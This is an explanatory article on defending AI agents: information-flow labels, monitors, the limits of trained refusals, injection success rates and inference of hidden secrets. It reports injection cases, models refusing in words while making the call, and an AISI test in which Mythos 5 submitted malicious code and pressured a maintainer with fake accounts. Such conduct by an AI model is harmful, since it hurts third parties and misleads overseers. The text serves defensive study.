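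Both systems made their names in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with matching injection attacks. Using GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. The checks also stopped every injection against the ordinary agent. FIDES's advantage was that it could complete more tasks under those checks, as these completion rates without attacks show:

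| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of these losses came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Other losses came from the policy, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the trust rule is meant to prevent. A genuine bill and a forged one get the same label if both arrive in the same kind of file.

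*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL removed nearly all AgentDojo injections with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger drop in task performance. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 tasks, without any attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 others, the generated plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger planner might fix. But CaMeL and the researchers' own checker both blocked another 17 harmless tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that ELBA completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies.

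AgentDojo's standard attacks are no longer a good test of defences. Zhou and colleagues tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4, and all of them resisted all 105 Slack attacks without any policies. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a sub-agent's whole prompt with the attacker's text whenever it read an injection. Up to 42% of 735 attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This is better evidence for labels than the original scores, because the protection held even after a sub-agent was compromised. However, the policies also cut the number of tasks that Opus 4.8 completed under attack from 557 to 312.

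The labels have to survive whenever data moves between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL, with its data policies switched off to test only the separation of planning from data. One agent read a database of job applicants, a second summarised the results, and a third sent the summary to a colleague on Slack. An injected line in the database ended up in the summary, which the second agent pasted into its instruction to the third. The third agent's planner treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

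Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

### Getting an agent unstuck

In a system like this, each new piece of data the agent reads may remove permitted readers or trust from the context's label, and nothing it reads later can restore them. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a call fails because of its label, further reading cannot unblock it. An agent that opens one unvetted web page early in a long job may therefore be unable to finish.

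The APPA system responds to a blocked call with a list of permitted ways to proceed. The agent may be able to complete a missing earlier step, get approval for that exact call, or pass the data through an approved tool that removes the sensitive parts. It can also have a disposable copy of itself do the risky reading and return only values in a fixed format. For example, a support agent's copy can read a public web page and return a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The main agent never sees the page's text. An attacker could still make the copy return a false severity level, so the company has to decide whether to trust those values.

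Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 test runs with APPA, which completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and setting. On their office benchmark, the same attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of runs when the policies were open. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the office tasks, but only 56.5% without the disposable copies and 35% without the suggested ways forward. No attack succeeded in either case, so the security came from blocking, while the two recovery routes let the agent complete more tasks. However, the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, so the absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests.

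### Checks that need judgement

Labels can block too much because they don't show whether a particular text reveals a secret. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a defence whose monitor labels records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share. When the monitor has to check whether a text gives away protected records, a separate model compares the two. That model can't see the conversation, so an outsider can't persuade it to change its answer. In one test, outsiders asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and FlowSeal cut the share of sensitive items that leaked from 52.2% to 0.5%. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences. The separate model can still misjudge whether a text reveals a secret.

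Claude Code's auto mode relies more on judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model classifier that replaces the person who would otherwise approve each action. Fixed rules first allow file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, which might persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and the tool results, which might contain injections.

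A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer on each action, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the full system blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also collected 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The full system missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

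In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. No label records that distinction, and a fixed rule can only forbid the overwriting altogether. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user.

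Users may not be much of a safeguard. They approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier count and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates prove little on their own, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also showed approval fatigue, with their refusal rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

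Only six testers refused a command that auto mode had allowed. If testers and auto mode had both checked every command, they would have caught 89.6% of them instead of 89%. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a prepared environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Developers may look more carefully when their own files are at risk, but that wouldn't explain why the refusal rate fell as the prompts accumulated.

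One remedy is to ask for approval less often, which leaves people more attention for the remaining requests. Anthropic cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% by running it in a sandbox that allowed writing inside the workspace and denied network access by default. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections surely concern quality rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

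### What a monitor cannot enforce

Better rules and labels can't remove every limit. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what is possible for a monitor that watches the steps of a single run and stops the run before it breaks the policy. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own, without reference to other possible runs.
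- Once a run has broken it, nothing that happens later can repair the violation.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, meaning they require that some bad thing never happens. In Schneider's example, a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "nothing read" and "file read". It moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on it blocks every attempt to send.

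"The supplier eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good must eventually happen, rather than a safety property. The monitor can never declare a violation, because however long the assistant has delayed, it might still reply. Schneider's result doesn't cover tools that analyse a program before it runs, such as the checker from Nikolaou and colleagues. CaMeL's planner writes its whole program in advance, so the checker can explore every path through it. In one test, it rejected a plan that opened a security incident ticket and never resolved or escalated it. CaMeL's ordinary checks, which look at one call at a time, allowed that plan.

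Secrecy is a harder case, because it fails the first condition. Suppose the supplier asks whether the purchasing manager can meet in June, and an HR file records whether the company plans to dismiss the manager in May. Two assistants both read the file before they reply:

| | No dismissal planned | Dismissal planned |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A replies | "June is fine." | "June is fine." |
| Assistant B replies | "June is fine." | "Could we meet in April?" |

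Assistant A's reply doesn't depend on the secret, but Assistant B's reveals it to anyone who knows how B behaves. When no dismissal is planned, both assistants read the same file and send the same words, so the monitor sees two identical runs. The supplier can still learn from B's reply, though not from A's, that the manager's job is safe, because B would have written something else if a dismissal had been planned. The run doesn't show what either assistant would have written in that case, so the monitor can either allow the reply and let B leak the secret, or block it and stop A from sending a harmless message.

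A tester could expose B by running it twice with different HR files and comparing the replies. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of policies that require such comparisons. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where each system is the set of all its possible runs. One version of secrecy, called observational determinism, requires that for any two runs *t* and *t*′ of the system,

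if *t* and *t*′ start out looking the same to an outsider, they look the same throughout.

The two runs of Assistant A meet this requirement and those of Assistant B don't.

Clarkson and Schneider also show that removing runs from a system can destroy secrecy, although it can never break a safety property. A program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit has the same possible outputs whatever the secret is. If only the runs that output the secret bit remain, the program reveals the secret every time. A monitor also removes runs when it blocks them, so the pattern of its refusals can carry information.

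Schneider noted that monitors can still prevent unwanted flows by enforcing a stricter policy that is a safety property. Labels enforce such a policy. Once the HR file is in an assistant's context, the confidentiality rule blocks every later reply to the supplier. The rule stops Assistant B without requiring information about how B would have behaved in the other case, and it also stops Assistant A.

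Even FIDES doesn't enforce noninterference. Costa and colleagues say that doing so would essentially mean forbidding any call with publicly visible effects after any call that may read secret data. FIDES instead enforces a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers the data a call sends out but not the agent's choice of which calls to make. Suppose an assistant reads the HR file and then emails the supplier a public price list only if the company plans to dismiss the manager. The price list contains no secret, so its label permits the email. But a supplier who knows the pattern can learn about the planned dismissal from whether the price list arrives.

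## How far can a model's trained refusals be relied on?

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to email the supplier a complaint about damaged goods, with photographs the employee has faked. The supplier's address is on file, the photographs belong to the employee, and the supplier is allowed to read everything in the email. A monitor that checks recipients and labels would allow the call, although the email is an attempt at fraud. Stopping it requires some understanding of what the employee is trying to do, which the model may have.

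### How developers train a model to decline

A newly built language model continues whatever text it receives, including a request for help with fraud. Developers change this by training it further on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. This training adjusts the model until its replies resemble the examples. Then the model writes its own replies, a person or another model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

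Resistance to prompt injection comes from similar training. Developers plant instructions in emails, web pages and files, and reward the model for completing the user's task without obeying the planted instructions. The attacks have to be varied, or the model may learn to resist only those it has seen. OpenAI searches for new attacks with a model called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

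Both kinds of training change how likely the model is to act in a certain way. Neither makes any particular tool call impossible.

### The case for trained refusals

A fixed rule can block a web page, but it can't take account of why someone wants it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether models can. They gave seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a tool for fetching web pages. For each of 296 harmful tasks, they chose a relevant page and wrote two requests, one to use the page for the task and one to summarize it. The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the summary requests, while the rate for the harmful requests ranged from 8% to 90%, depending on the model.

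Nawal and colleagues then split 147 of the harmful requests into a topic, the operation the user wanted, and a detail such as "step by step". Replacing the operation with something neutral changed the fetch rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The rewording also made some requests vaguer or less natural, so the 19 points don't measure the effect of harmfulness alone. When a request kept the harmful topic but had a protective or educational purpose, six of the seven models fetched the page at least 99.7% of the time. A filter that looks for forbidden topics would have blocked these requests too.

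Trained refusals can also cover harms that nobody wrote a rule for. Iyer and Babu's risk-aware gate needs someone to list every risky tool and what authorises it. No such list would mention faked photographs, but a model that has learned from many kinds of fraud might recognise them as fraud. Whether an action is reversible also often depends on the situation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse.

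Another advantage is that the training stays with the model wherever it is used. A small firm that connects a model to its mailbox may have no monitor and no labels on its data, but it still gets a model that declines some harmful requests. OpenAI gives this layer the most weight. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the report released with the model, OpenAI calls model alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour. It also monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment as an additional layer.

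Refusal training can make a model less useful. In tests of security-related coding, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Developers can sometimes improve both safety and usefulness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

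### Does a refusal in chat carry over to a tool call?

Much refusal training teaches a model what to write in reply to a harmful request. An agent also has to decide whether to call a tool, and three studies from autumn 2026 examined whether this training carries over to that decision.

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three forms: as a plain chat message, with tools available, and with tools plus wording that pressured the model. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or omitting a required approval. The main measure is how many of the requests that a model refused in chat led to a forbidden call once it had tools. The researchers also varied the system message, which was neutral, encouraged tool use or reminded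 the model about safety.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call after refusing in chat: all system messages | Neutral message | Safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool calls more than twice as often. Command-R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was forbidden. Pressuring language raised the rate for Qwen and Mistral but made little difference to the other models, so most of the problem occurred even with ordinary wording.

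In Gupta and colleagues' study, only the tool prompts mentioned specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful request fixed and changed the context around it. They tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Telling the models that they were agents had little consistent effect. Showing them the tools lowered refusal in all eight, even when they were told to answer in prose. Telling them to act lowered refusal further.

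Refusal rates fell by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points from plain chat to the final condition, in which the models were told to act. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 94% of the requests to refusing 10%, while Gemma-4-12B went from 94% to 78%. Showing the models the tools alone accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop, or 23% to 62% after the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to make tool calls.

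The models could still detect harm when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues built a simple detector from the models' internal activity during chat, then applied it to the requests with tools. It ranked a harmful request above a harmless one between 76% and 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But at the same level of detected harm, a model was less likely to refuse when it had tools. In chat, the models refused even requests that registered as only mildly harmful, whereas with tools they mostly refused those that registered as strongly harmful.

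The refusals that remained were also easier to break when the models had tools. For seven of the models, the researchers took requests the model had refused both in chat and with tools, and ran an automated search for added text that would overcome the refusal. For Qwen3-32B, the search succeeded within 40 steps on 92% of these requests with tools and 8% in chat. It succeeded less often on the two Gemma models, at 20% and 25% with tools and never in chat.

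Gupta and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the models' internal activity. They identified a pattern of activity associated with refusal and found that, in four of their five models, it was weaker when the models had tools than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level reversed between 13% and 34% of the forbidden calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the model then made no call. Strengthening the pattern until nearly all forbidden calls disappeared also suppressed most legitimate calls or produced garbled text. The pattern is therefore useful for predicting forbidden calls, but adjusting it is too crude a way to prevent them.

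### Refusing and acting in the same turn

A model can decline a request in words and still carry it out. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, 33.6% of the tool calls made for harmful tasks came with a written refusal in the same turn. The share ranged from 0% for Mistral-7B to 47% for Mistral-Nemo. An office assistant that behaved this way could send an email and still tell the employee "I can't help with that."

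The tool in this experiment only fetched a page, so the call itself did no damage, but the reply could. When models fetched the page for a harmful task, an average of 74.5% of their replies were harmful. Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page, but it gave a harmful answer drawing on its training in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call. An evaluator has to examine both the calls and the text, and a reply that openly declines may still reveal a secret.

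Nawal and colleagues also tested whether more refusal training in chat would help. They trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. After training, the rate of fetching for harmful tasks fell by 61.5 points in Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 points in Hermes-3 and 19.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B. These three models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of the harmless requests.

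The training didn't work as cleanly on the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B fetched less for harmful tasks, but its fetch rate for harmless ones also fell, to 81%. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped fetching for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B began repeating fragments of tool calls. The researchers used one recipe and trained each model once, so better-tuned training might have worked on more of them. The three successes show that training a model on what it says can also change what it does, but a developer can't assume this has happened without testing the model with tools.

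The largest model in these three studies' main tests has 70 billion parameters, and several of the models date from 2024. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning where they could. Anthropic and OpenAI now test their models directly on harmful agent tasks, and the gap may well be smaller in their newest models. Nawal and colleagues did test three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which fetched the page for 21% to 44% of the harmful tasks. Newer models have since replaced all three.

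### How often do injections succeed?

An injected instruction can be harder to refuse than an openly harmful request. "Attach the price list" is an ordinary instruction when the employee gives it but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email, so the model has to judge an instruction's source as well as its content.

Developers publish success rates for such attacks, often broken down by number of attempts. The figures below for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran or supplied several of the tests.

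| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks from Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | – | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | – | 5.5% after 15 |
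| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | – | 2.0% after 15 |

The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but in the graphical one 78.6% of attacks succeeded by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced that to 57.1%. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the table is reliable only for comparing models that were given the same test.

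Resistance to injection attacks has still improved quickly. In 129 scenarios with a browser agent, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers choose their methods deliberately, so their success rate may be higher. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test that Anthropic reports.

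OpenAI's results show how much the source of an instruction matters. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, which hide the instruction in material that a tool returns, the average was 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for the related model Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These figures are shares of attempts in test environments, not the probability that a company using the model will suffer a breach.

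### From one attempt to many

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *q*, so the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each attack independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past a model's refusals, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% after 10 attempts, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.001%. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 independent test attacks without a single success.

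Real attempts aren't independent, however. For Opus 4.5, with *q* = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, it predicts near-certain success after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%. For Opus 4.7, with *q* = 0.1%, it predicts 9.5% after 100 attempts against a measured 5–6%, though rounding in *q* could account for the difference.

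One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that in a tenth of the scenarios an attack succeeds 47% of the time, and in the rest it never succeeds. The average on the first attempt is 4.7%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has still succeeded in only a tenth of the scenarios. More generally, let *Q* be the success rate in a randomly chosen scenario, and E an average over scenarios. If attempts within each scenario are independent, then

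1 − E[(1 − *Q*)^*n*] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[*Q*])^*n*.

The left side is the true average after *n* attempts, and the right side is what the simple formula predicts from the average rate. The formula therefore overstates the average risk when scenarios differ. It can also understate the risk, because an attacker who sees why one message failed can write a better one. A company whose assistant is in the vulnerable tenth is not protected by the low average.

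### When the user passes on the attack

A model can resist nearly every attack in a benchmark and still fail almost every time against one its training didn't prepare it for. In Anthropic's credentials exercise, for example, the agent complied in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment can hold when the attack arrives as the user's own request. That may be too pessimistic about training. A developer could train a model to stop and ask when told to send credentials to an outside address, as a careful colleague might, whoever gave the instruction. But programmers use credentials and contact outside servers all day, so a model that questioned every such step would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Blocking the agent's access to a file protects its contents without relying on the model to judge which steps to question.

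After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. A prompt written for one employee to paste could now reach other agents as an indirect injection. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### What a model calls harmful and what it does

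Sometimes a model takes a harmful action that no attacker asked for. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

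*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the institute's follow-up to an incident in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, the rate of attacks didn't fall. Yet when the researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

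A developer who had only asked Mythos 5 for its opinion would have been reassured. Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar gap between judgment and action in much smaller models, which detected the harm in a request and then complied. The causes may differ, since the smaller models received an openly harmful request, while Mythos 5 was pursuing a legitimate goal by illegitimate means. In both cases, recognizing harm didn't reliably stop the model from acting.

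The test's conditions limit how far its results apply to ordinary use. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. It had also deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. Without that access, the model could not have reached the software project, whatever it was disposed to do.

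Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. That makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model may behave better only when it recognises a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own measurements of this problem. Reviewers used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 met the threshold for this in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, up from 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

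## Can an agent work out what it was not shown?

A model that recognises a test has inferred something nobody told it. An AI office assistant can infer its employer's secrets in the same way, without opening the HR folder. Hiding a file protects its contents only to the extent that nothing else the agent can see hints at them. Those hints may come from a single email, a combination of documents, or the way the system refuses a request.

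### Clues in ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a Reddit user who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 correctly concluded that the user came from Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual manoeuvre. This is attribute inference, which means working out a personal fact, such as someone's age or income, from text that doesn't state it.

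The researchers read 520 Reddit profiles and recorded what they could establish about each writer's age, income, location and five other attributes. They asked nine models to guess the same attributes. The best model's first guess matched the researchers' label about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the label about 95% of the time. The labels were the researchers' own judgements, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers. The models did the work at about a hundredth of the human cost. They could still infer attributes after tools had removed names and other identifiers, because slang and context remained in the text.

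Several weak clues can quickly narrow down a person's location and age. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), someone complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout and the price of karak, and remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The place names point to Doha, and a teenager at school in 2010 would now be about 28 to 33.

Deleting the most revealing passages only partly prevents a system from working out what they reveal. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guesses people's attributes and records which posts led to each guess. The researchers tested it on the Reddit histories of 208 people, after discarding comments that openly stated the writer's age or sex. It still guessed these two attributes correctly 84.6% of the time, and a typical guess relied on about 3% of the person's posts. For 30 people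 whose attributes the system had guessed correctly, the researchers deleted those posts and ran it again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% after they deleted the same number of posts at random. Long histories, including mailboxes, contain other clues that can replace the deleted ones.

An agent with a search tool can also look for matches on the public web. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. Their agent correctly named 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that these users were easier to identify than most because they had never tried to hide. The agent also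 appears to have identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, although the researchers couldn't confirm every match. So if an employer removes the name from a staff complaint before the assistant reads it, the assistant may still be able to work out who complained.

Guesses from correlation go wrong for people who don't fit the pattern. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on three texts whose style didn't match the writer's age. The models misjudged the writers' ages, and their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. Three texts chosen to be difficult can't show how often this happens. A wrong guess can also do harm, because an assistant that wrongly concludes the purchasing manager is leaving may still tell others.

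### Facts that no training document states

The model can also use what it learned in training. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) asked whether removing a dangerous fact from the training data would keep a model from learning it. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on the distances, with some noise added, between known cities and a place called "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no document identified the place. Afterwards, with none of the distances in its context, the model could answer that City 50337 was Paris, and could name its country and a common local food.

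The model had combined evidence from thousands of separate examples without writing out any reasoning that a person could inspect. It didn't do this reliably, and in another of the five tasks it failed to learn certain mathematical functions from their inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now several generations old.

Later experiments extended the finding to the model's own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes how models trained to take the risky option in a series of choices could afterwards call themselves risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later.

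Suppose a company removes every message that mentions a planned dismissal from its mail, then trains a model on the rest. The model may still learn of the plan from cancelled meetings and handover notes. An administrator who inspects only the model's context will not find the plan there.

### Harmless pieces that reveal a secret together

Statisticians faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Suppose a payroll database gives salary totals for groups but never an individual's salary. The total for all 50 employees is $2,500,000, and the total for everyone except the purchasing manager is $2,430,000. Both totals cover large groups, but subtracting one from the other shows that the manager earns $70,000. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) uses a similar pair of queries to show why a minimum group size doesn't protect individuals.

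The database could remember earlier answers and refuse any query that, together with them, isolates too few people. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) notes that keeping track of past queries takes a lot of computation, and that several people can each ask part of what they need and then compare answers. A series of queries whose combined answers isolate one person is called a tracker, and an attacker can build one for any target with little effort.

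General knowledge makes the combination more revealing. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a university lecture, gives three sums:

*x* + *y* + *w* = 1, *y* + *z* = 1, *x* + *z* = 1.

If the variables could be any numbers, the sums would have many solutions. But suppose each variable is 1 if a certain employee is on the dismissal list and 0 if not. The last two sums make *x* and *y* equal, so the first becomes 2*x* + *w* = 1. The only solution is *x* = *y* = 0 and *w* = *z* = 1, so the employees represented by *w* and *z* are on the list and the other two are not.

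An agent combines information from different sources as part of its job. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, describe an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a lunch at the same time. The contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history contains "non-compete validity". Without any attack on the system, the assistant concludes that the user may be looking for a new job and mentions it in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

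Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic cases that meet three conditions:

- The conclusion is sensitive.
- No single tool result supports it.
- Some combination of at least two results does.

Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, and their answers stated or clearly implied the secret in 88.6% of cases. For GPT-5.4, one of the six, the figure was 86.4%. The average rate rose from 78.7% when the secret depended on two sources to 93.4% when it depended on five. Every case was designed to make the inference possible, so these rates don't show how often such disclosures happen in real offices.

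An answer that omits the secret doesn't prove that the agent missed it. The researchers also ran four of the models with extended reasoning and read the reasoning along with the answers. In 11% of the 4,000 runs, the secret appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The reasoning and answers together showed that the models had worked out the secret in at least 92% of the runs.

Telling the models to disclose only what the task required lowered the leakage rate in their answers from 81.4% to 69.8% with reasoning on, but only from 89.4% to 87.1% with reasoning off. Further training of one model, Qwen3-32B, lowered its leakage rate on a separate set of cases from 78.4% to 64.8%.

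Access limits have trouble with these cases because every source needed to infer the secret also contains something the task needs, so taking away a whole tool would make the task impossible. A filter that returns only the necessary fields might prevent the inference, and removing one clue would sometimes be enough. But in a real mailbox, another message may supply the same clue, as it did in Khan and colleagues' deletions.

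Dividing the data among several agents doesn't solve the problem if someone can question all of them. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) shows that an attacker can combine individually safe answers to infer a sensitive attribute. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, treats this as a separate kind of leak because every answer may comply with the policy. To detect this kind of leak, a monitor would need a record of what each asker has already learned from every agent.

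### What a refusal reveals

A system that tracks past answers can still leak information through its refusals. Suppose a database holds three employees' bonuses, in thousands of dollars: *x*₁ = 4, *x*₂ = 7 and *x*₃ = 9. The assistant may ask for the largest bonus in any group of employees. A program called an auditor checks each query against the earlier answers and refuses it if the true answer would expose one person's bonus.

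1. The assistant asks for max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃), and the auditor answers 9. Any of the three could have the bonus of 9.
2. The assistant asks for max(*x*₁, *x*₂). The true answer is 7, which would show that only *x*₃ can be 9, so the auditor refuses.
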